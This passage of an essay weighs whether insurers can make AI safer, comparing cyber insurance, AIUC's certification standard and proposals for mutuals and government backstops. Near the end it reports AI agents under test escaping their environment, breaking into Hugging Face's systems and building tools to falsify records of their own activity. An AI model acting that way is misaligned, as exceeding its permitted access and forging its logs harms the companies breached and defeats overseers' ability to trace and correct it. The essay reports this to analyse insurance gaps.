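In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and computer attacks. The hope was much like the one that advocates draw from Philadelphia. Insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, give discounts for them, and update their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, the market grew but the improvement in security did not follow. (Schwarcz is the same sceptic who wrote with Abraham.)

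Cyber insurers had trouble finding out how secure their customers were. Testing a large company's network takes time and expertise, so they relied mainly on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data but do it badly, or that it required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but forget to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security paid about the same as one that did not. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they raised premiums sharply.

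Trout replies that insurers have begun to solve this problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud providers that already hold much of the information. They also broadly agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits insurers' nervousness with making multi-factor authentication standard. But *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the market took roughly twenty years to mature and finds that it never developed the infrastructure to verify customers' security.

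Scanning addresses part of the complaint about questionnaires, since an insurer can look for an open weakness instead of asking about it. Compulsory controls are the modern equivalent of the Contributionship's rails and trap doors, and are probably the best evidence on Trout's side. But neither side compares breaches at insured companies with breaches at similar uninsured ones, which would be needed to show a net regulatory effect.

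Trout's figures on profits do not fill that gap. In 2017, the year of the large WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4 percent of premiums. An insurer can reach a figure like that by charging enough, whether or not its customers are secure. If it doubles its prices and claims stay the same, the percentage halves. Trout concedes that good pricing overall is little evidence that insurers price individual customers well, and that their policies exclude many catastrophes. He blames the later rise in claims on staff working from home during the pandemic. This may explain much of the rise, but not the surge that had already begun in 2019.

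### Lawyers instead of locks

Cyber insurers can also save money by strengthening their customers' legal defence. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so it gains just as much from a stronger defence as from a smaller loss. The Contributionship lacked this option and could avoid paying for a fire only by preventing it, not insuring the house, or disputing the claim. Avraham and Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers do shift losses onto their customers.

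Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's poor security causes expected harm of 100, and that victims can prove the company at fault for half of it. Its insurer expects to pay 50. A security upgrade costing 10 would reduce the harm to 70 and the insurer's payments to 35, a net gain of 5 for the insurer. Lawyers costing 5 could instead keep damaging evidence out of court and reduce the provable share to 30 percent. The insurer's payments would then fall to 30, a net gain of 15, but the expected harm would remain 100.

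Hiring the lawyers also makes the upgrade a bad investment. If only 30 percent of the harm can be proved, the upgrade would cost 10 and save the insurer 9. If the law made the company pay for all the harm regardless of fault, the same upgrade would save 30.

Trout reports that after some security breaches, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. The company is then less likely to learn how the attackers got in. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting detailed records of incidents for fear that plaintiffs will obtain them, although insurers would need those records to work out which precautions are effective. Trout also cites research by Shauhin Talesh, which found that insurers covering employment claims mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits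 rather than to run a fairer workplace.

Trout proposes requiring disclosure and assigning liability more clearly, so that there is less to gain from hiding evidence. He thinks laws that force companies to report breaches have had this effect. Schwarcz and Wolff say California's version of such a law, passed in 2002, led to the lawsuits that cyber insurance developed to cover. Both can be right, since disclosure makes breaches harder to hide and also lets victims know whom to sue.

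A single insurer covering a whole industry would easily pass the 40 percent test but might not solve the problem. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the usual practice in its industry. Trout points out that a monopolist might therefore avoid research into better precautions, because a higher standard would make customers who fell short of it easier to sue.

### Measured effects

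Studies that measure accidents have mixed results. Among those in Trout's survey, a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving for a possible discount. These drivers were safer than average to begin with and became 30 percent safer under monitoring. The two findings are compatible because drivers may relax when they have insurance and take more care when the insurer is watching. But Jin and Vasserman compared insured drivers with and without monitoring, so their result does not establish that monitored drivers were safer than they would have been with no insurance.

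Whether insurance reduces pollution seems to depend on the size of the accident. For small, frequent releases, Trout found one study in which insurance made companies' environmental performance worse and another in which it helped a little. For oil spills and leaking storage tanks, he concludes that insurance reduces harm on balance. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling found that outcomes improved when the law required insurance, which also supports the argument about judgment-proof companies.

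The research closest to Philadelphia's situation concerns housing insurance in Switzerland. Trout cites Gebhard Kirchgässner's work on public insurance monopolies there as evidence that a monopolist invests more in preventing losses, as the fire-wall example would predict. But these insurers are public bodies, so their public mission, rather than their lack of rivals, may explain some of that investment.

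## Does the lesson carry over to AI?

Even where insurers do reduce risk, the Philadelphia precedent applies to AI only if AI losses are enough like fires. Some are. When an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, a court made the airline honour it, which CSIS says cost 812 Canadian dollars. An insurer could pool thousands of losses like that. But a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, might also help someone make a biological weapon, and the resulting losses would be unlike those from any fire in Philadelphia. Everyday failures and catastrophes therefore need separate treatment.

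### Everyday failures of AI agents

A house fire hurt the owner first, so even an insured owner had reasons to be careful. When an AI agent leaks data or gives false advice, the victim is often a customer, and the companies behind the agent pay only what they legally owe. The developer of the underlying model may owe very little, because contracts often cap its liability. OpenAI's standard terms set the cap at what the business customer paid it over the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Most of the risk therefore stays with the business that builds or uses the agent. A premium that reflects risk gives that business a reason to restrict what the agent is allowed to do, but the business cannot repair the model.

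Inspection is promising for AI because an insurer can attack a working agent repeatedly at little cost, whereas Fox and Rhoads could not test a house by setting fire to it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, describes testers who try to trick an agent into leaking data, or who corrupt one agent's output to see whether the error spreads to others. It also cites an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar ability. The results varied greatly, apparently because some developers had better safeguards. An insurer needs to find such differences if it is to charge careful customers less.

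But the insurer has to get access first. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that most developers of AI agents publish little about safety or testing. Underwriters may also be too trusting. In a survey of the Lloyd's insurance market that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

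A nine-inch party wall stayed the same thickness throughout a seven-year policy, but AI agents change quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent insured for a year could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of the policy, and last year's claims would be a poor guide to next year's. Rapid change also helps insurers in one way, because developers replace much of their software every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to harm people than asbestos had.

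The comparison with fire is weakest for correlated losses. A fire insurer could limit them by covering houses in different streets. An AI insurer might sign up customers in different industries and countries who all use the same model, so a single flaw could cause losses for all of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80 percent of the business market for such models.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, or $10 million, and if the failures are independent it will hardly ever see more than twenty. But if the three developers share 80 percent of those customers equally, each supplies about 267. A defect in one developer's product that cost each of its customers $1 million would produce $267 million in claims, nearly 27 years of expected claims at once. The great fire of 1740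 ruined Charleston's insurer in much the same way.

Insurers limit this danger by capping their policies and excluding failures of the underlying model. Under that exclusion, a customer harmed by a defect in the model has no insurance and can recover perhaps a year's fees from its developer. The exclusion is also hard to apply. Trout and colleagues concede that without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether a false answer came from the model or from how the customer set it up.

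Insurers can probably handle everyday AI failures with low coverage limits and frequent testing. But most of these failures hurt a vendor's own customers, and Trout expects insurers to add little to safety in such cases.

### Catastrophes from frontier models

Trout has higher hopes for insurers in AI. He thinks frontier developers are racing for a huge market and have little reason to pay for safety research that rivals can copy, and that young companies tend to neglect rare disasters. An outside insurer with money at stake might insist on precautions that a developer would skip.

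The lesson is harder to apply to AI because the possible losses are so large. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion and almost none above that. By comparison, they estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. AI models are also harder to inspect than houses. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that such restrictions prevent insurers from evaluating the most advanced models.

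One common argument for insurance is that AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the damages they might owe. Trout tested this by asking which of them could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, and start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. His company figures date from mid-2025 and are now well out of date, but the reasoning still shows how little insurance can do about this problem. A developer that can already pay $20 billion is not judgment-proof for any loss that insurers could cover. In a disaster costing trillions, the developer and its insurer together could pay only a small fraction. Insurance would therefore mainly help with smaller developers and mid-sized disasters.

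Trout largely accepts this and bases his case on the race between developers and their neglect of shared research. His argument therefore depends on whether an insurer with a limited stake would do the research and inspection that developers neglect. Nuclear insurers did a good deal of both, but they dealt with only about a hundred reactors, which were at known sites and changed slowly.

### What AIUC sells

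AIUC's business combines a standard, testing and insurance. The standard, AIUC-1, has 50 requirements, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist. To be certified, a vendor must put the required safeguards in place, and auditors then try to make its agent fail, leak data or act dangerously. These tests are repeated every quarter. AIUC insures only certified products, and Fortune (2025) reports that its prices reflect how safe the system is.

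The requirements can be specific. To reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), AIUC-1 calls for filters that check answers against source material and for citations that users can follow. Trout and colleagues point out that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucinations. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, while ISO probably takes about five years to revise its own. However, AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, which are the main source of correlated losses.

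ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Its policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. CSIS puts AIUC's maximum coverage at $50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues say the largest businesses will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage as such policies now offer.

AIUC writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It took Moody's credit ratings as one of its models, which is an awkward choice because Moody's was paid by the companies it rated and, before 2008, rated mortgage securities far too generously. AIUC has a better reason to be strict than Moody's did, since a bad certificate can lead to a claim. But established insurers back its policies, so the strength of that reason depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself would bear.

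The best test of AIUC-1 would be to compare losses from certified agents with losses from similar uncertified ones. ElevenLabs has been a policyholder for less than a year, so there has been little time to collect this data. For AI as a whole, AIUC estimates that reported incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about four and a half times a year, which means incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. Because AIUC-1 appeared only in 2025, it cannot explain much of that fall, and Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

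They also cite a German survey on cyber insurance, in which insured businesses' losses rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy. That is encouraging, though insurers may have chosen customers whose security was already good.

Other insurers also sell cover for AI. Munich Re's aiSure pays out when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level, which avoids much of the argument about fault. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, but often only up to a small part of the policy's main limit.

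### The withdrawal of cover

Specialist policies are still a small part of the market. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers had not priced this risk, and many are now trying to remove it.

In January 2026, new standard forms took effect that let insurers exclude generative AI from a business's general liability policy. They come from Verisk, whose subsidiary drafts policy wording for American insurers. More than 60 insurers have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and CSIS, citing a report in The Information, says state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. With wording that broad, a business could lose its cover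 merely because the person suing it mentioned AI. Some insurers might not use their exclusions even after approval, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so.

CSIS calls this "regulation by withdrawal" and worries mainly that it will slow the adoption of AI. The CSIS paper recommends independent verification of AI systems, and it was sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such verification. The effect on safety could go either way. A business without insurance pays for its own mistakes, so it has no moral hazard, but it also has no insurer checking its safeguards. Businesses that keep using AI without cover are much like the owners of Philadelphia's wooden houses after 1769.

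The leading developers cannot buy enough cover either. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case and is using its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive can help a company set money aside, but it doesn't provide an independent assessment of the risk.

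In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosanes explains in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* why it was unclear whether insurance would pay. Most cyber policies apply only when an unauthorised person breaks in or someone uses malicious code, and nobody had directed this attack. Insurers usually write liability policies on the assumption that a person or company was negligent. Neither company had announced a claim by late August.

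The agents also spent days building tools to falsify records of their own activity. That should worry insurers, who would need those records to work out what caused a loss.

Insurers were already uneasy about AI agents before OpenAI acknowledged its part in the break-in. Verisk confirmed on 10 July, eleven days before the acknowledgement, that it was drafting exclusions for agents. This timing does not fit CSIS's account, which says the insurance market reacted to the break-in with more exclusions.

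Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more hopeful. According to CSIS, they argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI is insurable "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber risk. The new products give this forecast some support, but it is about whether businesses will be able to buy insurance, and Abraham has long doubted that insurers make their customers safer. The history of cyber insurance suggests that AI insurance could become widely available without making the businesses that buy it safer.

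### Proposed repairs

AIUC does not expect the market to deal with catastrophes alone. The 2026 report it led recommends that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents, and suggests exploring special liability rules, a mutual for AI developers and government backstops. Trout, who now works at AIUC, also proposed compulsory insurance in research he did before joining. The Transformer article, by contrast, praises market incentives over regulation.

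Trout would make developers liable for certain catastrophes regardless of fault, and *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends no-fault liability for some AI harms. Insurers would then gain nothing by paying lawyers to dispute negligence. Lawyers could still argue about which company caused the harm, so one option is to make a single company liable to victims, as the law does with nuclear operators. But the other companies would then have less reason to take care. For example, if victims could sue only the model's developer, a business that ignored warnings about its AI agent would have little to fear unless the developer could later recover the money from it.

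Trout argues that a mutual owned by the developers could pay for shared safety research and that members would watch one another closely, because one company's accident would damage the whole industry. Afroze, in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, takes inspiration from the mutual clubs that shipowners established in 1855. But there are only a few frontier developers. If five shared losses equally, each would bear 20 percent of any loss, compared with about 0.7 percent for a member of the Contributionship in 1752. A share that large would keep members careful but make the mutual a poor way to spread the cost of a disaster. The members would also be fierce rivals, and Trout suggests they lend the mutual their engineers, who might then have to inspect a competitor's unreleased models.

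Developers might not form a mutual voluntarily, so Trout considers compulsory insurance. He thinks a broad requirement with coverage limits of around $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would use captives. He would instead require only the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, and would not let them use wholly owned captives.

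The main objection is that nobody may sell such a policy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and he thinks they probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, if anyone offered it. Trout answers that the government could force insurers into a joint pool. Even then, the policy would cover only 4 percent of a $50 billion catastrophe. The insurer would still want to make such an event less likely, but it would save nothing by reducing losses above $2 billion.

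Several states are trying a milder approach, which CSIS describes as rewarding verification without requiring insurance. A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 sets up a pilot scheme to license organisations that verify AI systems, and verified systems will get some credit in court. Bills in Ohio and California would give verified systems stronger legal protection.

A government backstop would pay for losses too large for insurers and developers. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act, under which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident and the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more before the government pays. A backstop can encourage carelessness, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance scheme has done this. They reply that the government would have to step in after a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well charge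 premiums and set safety conditions beforehand.

It would also be hard to define what the backstop covers. A reactor accident happens at one known site, whereas a defective model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once. The law would have to specify when those losses count as one catastrophe. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya cyberattack. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and the parties did not settle until January 2024.
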